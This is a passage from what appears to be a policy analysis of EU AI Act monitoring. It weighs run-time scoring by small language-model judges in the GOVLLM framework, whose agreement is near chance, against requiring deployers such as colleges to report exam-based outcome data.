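Another proposal is to score a system's outputs as it produces them. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) calls the belief that a system which passed an assessment still complies later "compliance fiction". In Dussert's open-source framework, GOVLLM, small language models judge each answer from another language model against criteria such as transparency, privacy and human oversight. A person must approve a model before it enters use. If the model's score later falls below a set threshold, the software quarantines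 it until it has been re-evaluated, so nobody has to notice the decline first.

The judges are the weak point. Dussert tested four of them on 49 example exchanges, each with four yes-or-no questions. Averaged over three question orders, they agreed with the expected answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. A panel that used the best judge for each criterion reached 72.6%, but that figure is probably too high because Dussert chose the judges using the same examples. The judges were small models running on a laptop, and larger ones might do better. The drift detection works as software, but Dussert has not validated it on data from real use.

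Suppose that a judge assessed placements instead of compliance and was right 72.6% of the time, whether or not the placement was correct. By a rough calculation, it would flag 29.7% of placements when the tool's error rate was 5%, and 31.9% when it was 10%. The verdicts would be immediate, but the difference is so small that the college would not reach the 80% mark until month 36. Using exam results, it would reach the mark in month 15, despite the six-month wait. If ten colleges pooled their data, they would reach it in month 11 with the judge and month 10 with exam results.

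That assumes the judge never changes. If its accuracy slipped from 72.6% to 70.1%, it would flag as many placements as if the tool's error rate had doubled. In Dussert's tests, changing the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement by 11.2 percentage points. A judge that sees only the application and the placement also has no correct answers to compare against, so it cannot detect a change in what the right placement is.

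When choosing between models, GOVLLM can also add in the change in each model's score over the last few evaluations. This would favour an improving model over a declining one, but like any comparison with recent results, it would barely register a slow decline.

Run-time scoring is therefore more useful for rules that software can check reliably, such as not revealing personal data, than as a substitute for outcomes. It can also help the college decide which placements to review first.

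### Requiring deployers to collect labels

The most direct remedy would be to require deployers to record outcomes and send the provider regular counts. This would take the college little extra work, since the exam results already exist. If it recorded only one result in five, it would need 17 months of data and reach the 80% mark in month 23, after 87.5 extra errors. If it recorded every result, it would reach that mark eight months sooner, with 40 fewer students misplaced.

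A duty to count errors would also counter deployers' incentive not to count them. Under Article 26(5), a college that counts errors may find a reason to suspend a tool it relies on, while a college that never counts them is less likely to find one.

The coming template cannot create a duty to share outcomes, because it is non-binding and covers the provider's plan. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers among the Commission's plans for 2026. Those guidelines could recommend sharing outcomes, but they could not amend Article 26.

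A general duty to report outcomes would be much harder to justify where they are expensive or intrusive to obtain, as they are for applicants whom a ranking tool rejects. A proportionate rule could require deployers to report the outcomes they already record. Where they record none, it could call for a small, independently checked sample, such as applications that recruiters assess before seeing the tool's score.
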